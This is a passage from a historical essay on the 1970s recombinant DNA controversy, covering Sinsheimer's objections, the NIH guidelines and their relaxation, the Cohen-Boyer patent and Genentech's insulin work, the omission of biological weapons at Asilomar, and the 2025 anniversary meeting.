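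By the time of Asilomar, Sinsheimer was among those who saw something to worry about. He remembered the participants being far more interested in the scientific results than in the hazards. He concluded that there had never really been a moratorium, because David Hogness of Stanford described shotgun experiments with fruit-fly DNA. This was unfair to Hogness, since the moratorium had not covered ordinary animal DNA. Sinsheimer had some sympathy for those who carried on, because they had no other way to answer their questions and a young scientist had about seven years to earn tenure.

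He thought most people went home expecting someone to develop a safely crippled strain of *E. coli* within a month or two. It took Roy Curtiss, who led the effort, a year or more, and the bacteria were still hard to work with.

Six months after the conference, Sinsheimer's concerns went well beyond laboratory accidents. *Tinkering with genes* (Dixon, 1975) reported his August speech to the Genetics Society of America, in which he said that humanity had not earned the right to try genetic engineering because it could not foresee the consequences. He asked whether people wanted to take responsibility for life on the planet and for their own evolution. He also told an audience of geneticists that "there can be unwanted knowledge". His *Recombinant DNA: On Our Own* (October 1976) described the dispute as the start of a larger one over humanity's new power to redirect evolution.

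Taken literally, the remark about unwanted knowledge is an argument for leaving some questions alone. Sinsheimer did not take it that far; he continued doing genetic research and helped start the Human Genome Project in the 1980s. In *The Strands of a Life*, Sinsheimer (1994) wrote more mildly that the growth of knowledge had increasingly strained people's ability to use it wisely.

### The evolutionary barrier

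Sinsheimer's most distinctive argument was a hypothesis about evolution. He held that natural barriers keep bacteria, which have no cell nucleus, from exchanging genes with animals, plants and fungi, which have one, so a bacterium with animal genes would be new in the history of life. It would reproduce and then evolve in ways nobody could predict, and it might disturb other living things long after the experiment was over. In a letter of 28 October 1976 to the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, he complained that the NIH guidelines ignored these ecological and evolutionary hazards.

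This concern started from ordinary biology, though *Time* thought some people might call it mystical. Cohen wrote in *The Manipulation of Genes* that natural barriers normally prevent unrelated organisms from exchanging genetic information, and that biologists still understood those barriers poorly. The disagreement was over how tight the barriers are and whether genes crossing them causes harm.

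In March 1977 Singer (1977) wrote to Milton Gordon, a biochemist at the University of Washington, that his data contradicted Sinsheimer's argument that the natural barrier to gene exchange was absolute. Gordon studied *Agrobacterium tumefaciens*, a soil bacterium that causes tumours in plants by inserting some of its own DNA into their cells. Singer also mentioned *E. coli* from cancer patients that seemed to make a human hormone. But she pointed out that the exchange in Gordon's plants was connected with a disease, much as people worried about recombinant DNA had imagined. Gordon's finding therefore weakened Sinsheimer's claim that the barrier was complete, but gave some support to Sinsheimer's fear of what might happen when genes crossed it.

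Davis replied more broadly that barriers between species evolved because most random combinations of genes produce unfit offspring, so breaching them should mostly produce failures. He also argued that the shotgun experiment had already happened in nature. Bacteria can take up loose DNA, and those in the gut live among DNA fragments from dying cells of the gut lining. By his estimate, human beings produce between 10²⁰ and 10²² bacterial cells a day, so over millions of years some must have picked up mammalian genes. If those genes had given the bacteria a large advantage, biologists would find short stretches of mammalian DNA in *E. coli*, and Davis said they did not.

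This makes a disastrous accident much less likely, but the argument has gaps. Biologists had sequenced only small parts of *E. coli*'s DNA by January 1977, so they could easily have missed a few mammalian pieces. A stray fragment in the gut is also less likely to last than a gene researchers put into a plasmid, which the bacterium copies as it divides. Davis was talking about random fragments, so his reasoning does not cover genes deliberately altered to work in bacteria.

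Sinsheimer wrote in his letter that nobody knew whether the hazard existed, but that if it did, it would be "uniquely irreversible". He was arguing about the burden of proof. Davis and Singer could make the hazard look less likely, but no experiment could determine how much reassurance people should demand before taking an irreversible step.

### Ten laboratories and a petition

Sinsheimer raised a more practical objection when the NIH invited him to comment on the guidelines at a public meeting in Washington in February 1976. He accepted that its committee could rank experiments by how worrying they were. But the ranking did not show how dangerous any experiment was, so the committee had no scientific basis for deciding how much containment those in the middle required. He thought the committee set the levels so that researchers could use P1 or P2 laboratories for the experiments they most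 wanted to do, without building anything new.

Sinsheimer wanted stricter, enforceable guidelines. He thought the government might start by building about ten laboratories with very high containment, which researchers could travel to. Meanwhile, it could fund a crash programme on the genetics of a heat-loving microbe that would not grow under ordinary conditions. He and Chargaff agreed that researchers should replace *E. coli*, though Sinsheimer named a possible substitute. As chairman of the editorial board of the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, he required researchers publishing recombinant DNA papers to state that they had followed the guidelines, and he persuaded some other journals to do the same.

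His October letter became part of a campaign for federal regulation. On 11 November 1976 the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Environmental Defense Fund petitioned David Mathews, the secretary of health, education and welfare. They attached the letter and another from Alan McGowan, president of the Scientists' Institute for Public Information, who supported their call for public hearings. They asked Mathews to apply the NIH guidelines immediately to everyone, including private companies, and then hold hearings on permanent rules and on whether some of the research should happen at all. They argued that he already had the legal power to act because he could control communicable diseases, and a harmful recombinant bacterium could cause one.

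The petitioners traced the guidelines back to Asilomar and objected that scientists doing the research had written them. The public had its first chance to comment in February 1976, and the NIH condensed the outside comments into ten typed pages of questions for the committee that had written the draft. The petitioners said the final version was not significantly different from the draft. They took no position on whether the safety standards were adequate, but Sinsheimer's letter supporting the petition went further because he thought they were not.

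By 1991 Sinsheimer believed the hazard had been far smaller than he had feared, though he still thought his position had been reasonable given what he knew at the time. He said that "we muddled through" and "we were lucky," and he gave the guidelines little credit for the outcome because he doubted they would have worked against a major hazard.

### The laboratory at Caltech

While Sinsheimer was calling for stricter rules, Caltech was building a P3 laboratory in his division, and his opponents questioned his sincerity. In *A Statement*, dated 20 December, Sinsheimer (1976) confirmed that recombinant DNA research was under way at Caltech and said that he had considered banning it. He decided that a chairman had no right to forbid a legal experiment because he personally disliked it, although he could try to dissuade his colleagues. He also thought a ban would make Caltech lose its place in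 molecular biology and barely reduce the danger to the public, since 40 or 50 other institutions would carry on. He thought only national, and ideally international, rules made sense.

Berg read the statement but was not satisfied, and on 30 December he wrote to Sinsheimer that he was astonished by Sinsheimer's naivety. Sinsheimer was telling audiences around the country that P3 work belonged in a few federally supervised laboratories, yet he had reportedly helped raise money for one at Caltech. He had also advised a San Diego city panel not to let the University of California build P3 facilities there. Berg asked how Sinsheimer could try to force other institutions out of the field if he would not withdraw his own division.

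Sinsheimer's general defence is sound, because someone can argue for a stricter law and still follow the existing one, particularly if acting alone would achieve almost nothing. But he treated San Diego differently from Pasadena, which is a serious problem for him. If local bans were pointless in Pasadena, they were pointless in San Diego too, and his statement gives no reason for the difference.

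His own experiments also caused a dispute. He said that they combined genes only from microbes that already exchange DNA in nature, so they did not cross the barriers he was worried about. That was consistent with his hypothesis. Singer replied in January 1977 that such work still counted as recombinant DNA research under the guidelines, and that the genes, which let bacteria take nitrogen from the air, were not obviously harmless. She did not blame him for refusing to impose his views on his colleagues, but said his own research made her feel less obliged to consider his arguments carefully. That was a reasonable response to a campaigner, but it had no bearing on whether genes cross between bacteria and animals, or on what happens when they do.

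## What experiments and later records showed about the objections, 1977–2026

Chargaff and Sinsheimer both wanted researchers to stop using *E. coli* because it lives in people. The strength of this objection depended on what the laboratory strain, K-12, could do if it escaped. Specialists in infectious disease, who could judge this better than most of the people at Asilomar, met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 to discuss whether foreign DNA could turn K-12 into a dangerous germ.

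### Falmouth and the polyoma experiment

Specialists at the 1977 Falmouth workshop thought the E. coli strain K-12 was very unlikely to become capable of causing an epidemic. K-12 does not settle in a normal human gut, and a bacterium needs several traits at once to cause an epidemic, which one stray piece of DNA would not supply. According to Fredrickson, scientists stopped treating this as a serious hazard only after the workshop.

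Much of the reasoning was available in 1975. The plasmid group's report at Asilomar contained similar estimates, but Fredrickson writes that the debate moved too fast for people to think them over. Three months later, Ephraim Anderson, who had brought some of the evidence, described the participants as "innocents abroad" who were considering hazards nobody knew to exist. He had still voted for the final statement, and in 1990 he explained that he had not had time to consider all the issues.

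The Falmouth meeting only partly answered Chargaff's question of whether a dying K-12 cell might pass its foreign DNA to a healthier strain. Researchers reduced this danger by choosing plasmids that cannot transfer themselves between cells, so some of the safety came from biological containment rather than from the weakness of K-12. Even scientists who now thought the risks were exaggerated conceded that they needed more experiments on the survival of a wider range of altered organisms.

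The NIH also tested directly whether bacteria carrying the DNA of an animal virus could infect an animal. Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and their colleagues used polyoma, a virus that infects mice easily. Working in a maximum-containment laboratory at Fort Detrick, they put polyoma DNA into K-12, fed the living bacteria to mice or injected them, and checked the mice for infection. In the results they published in 1979, none of the mice given bacteria carrying the viral DNA in a plasmid became infected. Purified recombinant DNA did cause infection when injected if it contained two copies of the viral DNA end to end, but it was far less infectious than the virus itself.

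This was close to the experiment Berg had postponed in 1971, and the result was reassuring. Critics objected that the researchers had tested only one virus in one kind of animal, and that the doubled DNA had given the virus a new way to infect. The first objection is fair, since a gene for a toxin or a hormone could do harm without infecting anything. The second is weaker, because people exposed to an escaped bacterium would not be injected with its purified DNA.

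The experiment also came late, and its full results appeared after the NIH had begun to relax its guidelines, so Falmouth probably did more to change minds. In his memoir, Fredrickson calls it a paradox that the Asilomar rules made the actual risks harder to determine by restricting research so severely.

The discovery of introns in basic research was also reassuring. Most animal genes contain these stretches, which a cell must cut out of its working copy of the gene before it can make the protein. Bacteria lack the machinery to do this, so a random piece of animal DNA will seldom produce a working protein in them. This made Sinsheimer's "shotgun" experiments look much less dangerous, and Yi counts it among the reasons the NIH loosened its rules.

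*Promise and Hazards of Recombinant DNA Research* (1976), published in the FAS Public Interest Report, the newsletter of a scientists' group founded by atomic physicists, had already pointed out that if animal genes could not work in bacteria, much of the promise of the research would disappear along with some of the danger. Researchers soon got around this by building genes without introns, which can work in bacteria, so the reassurance does not apply to them.

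### The campaign against a federal law

Signers of the 1974 letter used the new evidence to oppose the bills that Congress was considering in 1977 and 1978. They now thought their early fears had been exaggerated. They argued that more than 250 investigations had produced no sign of harm, and that altered bacteria had not outcompeted their parent strains in the cases tested. They also argued that a new law would create an expensive bureaucracy and slow research that had already isolated the insulin gene.

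The evidence about K-12 was good, but the count of harmless experiments was less convincing because a few hundred experiments cannot rule out a rare accident. Researchers had also done much of the work under containment, so its safety record partly supported the rules.

The scientists added that the government already had enough power, because the health department could control disease organisms under existing law. Environmental groups had relied on the same power in their 1976 petition for tighter regulation, but the scientists wanted it used instead of a new law.

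Stanley Cohen was heavily involved in the opposition to legislation, and Congress never passed a law. The NIH kept control of the rules and made its first substantial relaxation at the end of 1978. At about the same time, it added more people from outside molecular biology to its advisory committee, at the urging of the secretary of health, education and welfare. The critics therefore got broader representation at a time when the committee had less to restrict.

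By early 1979 Maxine Singer was complaining that the committee had come to resemble a "ponderous" regulatory agency. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served on it for three terms, recalls this in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. He adds that in 1980 and 1981 some of the Asilomar organisers supported proposals to abolish the committee and make the rules voluntary. Fredrickson refused, as did the committee's new chairman, Ray Thornton, who as a congressman had chaired the hearing at which Jonathan King testified. They relaxed the rules further but kept the committee, and by about 1982 local institutions were handling most of the remaining oversight.

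The evidence had changed, and the Asilomar statement had promised to move risk levels up or down as people learned more, but a critic could also say that the scientists had accepted rules only while the public was watching. Walters thinks the guidelines' main fault was that they lacked a clear procedure for revision, so any proposal to change them looked like an attempt to break them. He estimates that Asilomar and the committee together delayed the research by two or three years at most.

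### The patent and the race for insulin

Science for the People had argued in general terms that researchers stood to gain from moving fast. Records that historians later opened show a specific financial interest that most people at Asilomar did not know about.

In May 1974 Niels Reimers, who managed technology licensing at Stanford, read about the frog DNA experiment in the *New York Times* and saw that the method might be worth money. Cohen was hesitant, but on 24 June he filed an invention disclosure with the university. A month later he and Herbert Boyer signed the letter calling for the moratorium. Stanford applied for a patent on their behalf that November, while the moratorium was in force. The patent office accepted most of the claims to the method on 31 March 1975, a month after the conference. In April 1976 Boyer and Robert Swanson, a venture capitalist, founded Genentech to make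 drugs with the method.

At least five people at Asilomar knew about the patent application: Cohen, Boyer, Berg, John Morrow and Robert Helling. Morrow and Helling had worked on the experiments but were not named as inventors, and both refused to sign away a claim. In January 1975 Morrow wrote to Cohen and Boyer asking how they could patent work that the NIH had largely paid for, and he also wrote to Berg. Helling asked Cohen about the patent during the conference, but Cohen would not discuss it. In *Rolling Stone*, Michael Rogers described a man hiding behind his hat "like a newly busted big-time mobster", and Cohen later admitted it was him.

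Cobb writes in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025) that Berg was horrified when he learned of the patent a few weeks before the conference. Stanford officials and biochemists met in Berg's office to discuss whether to give the invention away, drop the application or carry on. Berg worried that publicity would derail the discussion of safety. Cobb thinks that if the news had come out, people would have seen the attempt at self-regulation as a way to get rich quickly.

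That would have been unfair to most of the organisers. Berg had reservations about patenting academic work, and the rules he promoted slowed the use of Stanford's invention. Cohen had a direct interest in the patent but voted against the conference statement. He said that he would not gain personally and that he wanted any profits to go to the university rather than to companies. Genentech is also weak evidence about motives in February 1975, because Boyer founded it fourteen months later. He had, however, been thinking about making hormones as early as 1974.

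The records do support a narrower charge. Berg knew that two of the participants were involved in a patent application covering the technique, but he did not tell the others, even though he was asking them all to trust one another's judgement of the risks. They should have been able to take the application into account, even if it changed nobody's vote.

Commercial competition soon tested how well scientists would follow their own rules. Early in 1977 Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher in San Francisco, was trying to copy the rat insulin gene with a plasmid that the NIH had approved but not yet certified for use. Yi dates the experiments from 16 January to 3 March. The laboratory discovered the mistake on 4 February but kept working with the bacteria before eventually destroying them. A writer who spent 95 days in Boyer's laboratory around that time reported that "it seemed almost chic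 not to know the NIH rules". Singer, however, had told the Academy forum that researchers were destroying material they had made legitimately, so compliance evidently varied a good deal.

Genentech legally avoided the strictest rules. Copying the natural human insulin gene required a P4 laboratory, so Boyer paid chemists at the City of Hope hospital, near Los Angeles, to build an artificial gene. The NIH mainly restricted work with unknown fragments of animal and viral DNA, which an artificial gene did not contain. The team used bacteria to make the human hormone somatostatin in 1977 and insulin in 1978. The safety rules thus helped decide which company made insulin first, an effect neither side had expected in 1975.

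Cobb notes that genetically engineered microbes now make the insulin people use. Science for the People had dismissed such benefits as unreal, and it was wrong about insulin. Its complaint that drugs were expensive because of profit is better supported, since Cobb also writes that the technology has yet to deliver the promised cheaper drugs.

### Biological weapons

Hardly anyone complained in 1975 that David Baltimore had kept biological weapons off the agenda, although the idea that gene manipulation could have military uses was familiar. Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who later signed the open letter to Asilomar, had discussed such uses in a course that Janet Mertz took before she moved to Stanford in 1970.

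The FAS Public Interest Report warned in April 1976 that someone could deliberately put genes from disease-causing or toxin-producing organisms into hosts that spread quickly, and that the danger might before long rival that of nuclear weapons. It said this danger alone would have justified halting the research if the benefits had not been so promising. But it did not blame the conference. It praised the researchers for "unprecedented restraint and caution", and most of its discussion was about accidents.

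The charge that the organisers deliberately avoided the subject came mostly from historians, much later. In *Spineless. Again*, Wain-Hobson quotes a recent email from Susan Wright, who has written extensively on the early regulation of the field. Wright argues that the conference was meant to support an earlier decision to have the NIH develop voluntary safety controls, so the organisers had to exclude questions about military, industrial and medical uses. The order of events fits her argument, since Berg's committee had asked for the NIH rules in 1974 and the NIH committee met the day after the conference. But the order of events does not show what the organisers intended, and they could have condemned weapons without endangering the NIH's plans.

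At the conference, Cohen, Novick and colleagues had suggested in the plasmid working group's report, *Proposed Guidelines on Potential Biohazards Associated with Experiments Involving Genetically Altered Microorganisms*, that military use might be the greatest hazard of all, and had urged an international treaty to prohibit it. In the final statement, Berg and colleagues warned that large-scale use in "industry, medicine and agriculture" might cause serious problems in the longer term, but they did not mention weapons. The organisers already had the plasmid group's report, so they chose to leave the subject out.

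By Cobb's account, their reason was that the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 seemed to have dealt with the matter. The treaty banned developing such weapons and came into force a month after Asilomar. But it had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union had recently begun a large secret weapons programme in breach of it.

Five Soviet scientists attended the conference. On the last morning one of them, Alexander Bayev, said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. Cobb writes that the "affable members of the Soviet delegation" were involved in the secret programme, though he does not say what each did. Fredrickson visited Bayev in Moscow in 1978 and gave him the proposed changes to the NIH guidelines.

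The treaty was plainly not a good enough reason to avoid discussing biological weapons, but it is much less clear that discussing them would have helped. A resolution passed at Asilomar could not have stopped a secret programme, and the Soviet delegates would probably have voted for it. The containment rules could not have helped either, because they were meant to prevent accidents, and someone building a weapon wants an organism that survives outside the laboratory.

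### Human genes and the narrow agenda

Beckwith had predicted that recombinant DNA would lead to the genetic engineering of people, while Singer thought society could decide about uses as they arose. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA without authorisation to try to treat two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. An NIH inquiry found that he had broken both the recombinant DNA guidelines and the rules protecting human subjects, and the NIH penalised him through his grants.

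That seems to support Beckwith, but later events were closer to what Singer expected. A presidential commission on bioethics reported on human genetic engineering in 1982. The NIH committee then took on reviewing proposed treatments one by one and published its standards. Doctors carried out the first authorised gene transfer in 1990. These reviews gave the ethical discussion the broader setting Singer had been unable to name in 1977. But they came only after somebody had already gone ahead, and they covered treatments for individual patients, not the social uses that worried Beckwith most.

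Sheldon Krimsky, who had served on the Cambridge review board, made the most systematic case against the conference's procedure in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982). As Fredrickson summarises it, Krimsky found fault with the choice of participants, the unclear way of reaching decisions, the limits on what people could discuss, the lack of public participation and the handling of dissent. He suggested that the organisers could have

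- asked health organisations to nominate experts in infectious disease, immunology and medical microbiology;
- invited anyone to submit papers;
- gone to environmental organisations for expertise;
- brought in groups concerned with health at work.

Yi recounts an episode in which an open call for papers might have made a difference. Before the conference, Donald Brown, who led the group on animal and plant DNA, asked Signer about the risks of hybrid organisms. Signer offered to talk about the social consequences of genetic engineering, including eugenics and who controls the direction of research, but he was not invited.

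Most of Krimsky's alternatives would have brought in more experts rather than ordinary citizens. They address the complaint that the meeting was narrow and lacked relevant knowledge better than they address Science for the People's complaint about who should decide. Krimsky also admitted that opening up the process risked losing control of the issues.

Fredrickson replied that nobody should judge Asilomar with hindsight, and he ruled out as evidence both the absence of disasters since 1975 and the benefits of the research. This is a good rule for judging the organisers' caution, but it does little to answer Krimsky's objection, since they could have written to an environmental group in 1974 without knowing anything about the future.

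Berg later defended the conference by saying it had won the public's trust, because the people who pointed out the risks had the most to gain from ignoring them. Walters agrees that it increased public confidence. But several years of hearings, local bans and draft laws followed, so whatever trust it earned did not come quickly.

In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that the conference's legacy lies in its approach to self-regulation rather than in its specific rules, and he calls its reputation "near-mythic". Scientists now cite it as a model in which researchers govern themselves, gain the public's trust and secure the benefits of a technology. On that reading, the critics' objections still matter even though the NIH later relaxed the rules, because other fields may copy the procedure.

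### A wider meeting in 2025

The fiftieth anniversary provided a rough test of Krimsky's warning. In February 2025 the historian Luis Campos and the bioengineer Drew Endy brought about 300 people from six continents to Asilomar to discuss the future of biotechnology. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* lists social scientists, policymakers, artists, undergraduates and a group of 60 younger participants among them. Critics of the industry and members of Indigenous communities also attended, and the programme this time included biological weapons.

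Cobb, who took part, reports that the organisers soon found they could not get agreement on a document even for each of the five themes. Instead they published every statement that about 30 people would sign, 27 statements in all. Two statements on using genetic engineering in conservation set out the arguments on both sides. Richard Roberts, a Nobel laureate who had attended in 1975, complained that he had not seen a clear agenda.

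Widening the meeting did not guarantee that people would discuss the hardest subjects either. Cobb says there was no debate about altering human embryos and little about experiments that make viruses more dangerous, although the organisers had specifically raised those experiments. Wain-Hobson, a virologist who campaigns against them, accuses the participants of avoiding the subject out of timidity. He contrasts this with their readiness to condemn "mirror life", bacteria that would be built from mirror-image molecules and that nobody can yet make.

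The comparison with 1975 is loose because only the earlier meeting had a decision to make. Still, Krimsky was right that a broader meeting is harder to steer. The 1975 conference agreed on its rules in three and a half days partly because Berg had chosen the participants and the question.

Cobb's main lesson from both meetings is that no technology is inevitable, because each results from funding choices that powerful interests make, and that regulating or banning one may simply be sensible. He argues that people should debate a technology before it becomes commercial, and that they have left it too late with artificial intelligence because large financial interests are already involved. Beckwith made this argument in 1977 with less emphasis on money. The history of recombinant DNA only partly supports it. Stanford had already applied for its patent when the Asilomar conference met, yet the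 NIH still imposed rules strict enough to change how Genentech made insulin. But those rules depended on federal grants, and companies followed them voluntarily. By 1995 industry was spending $18.6 billion a year on health research in the United States and the federal government $13.4 billion, so a rule tied to grants would have reached a smaller share of the work.
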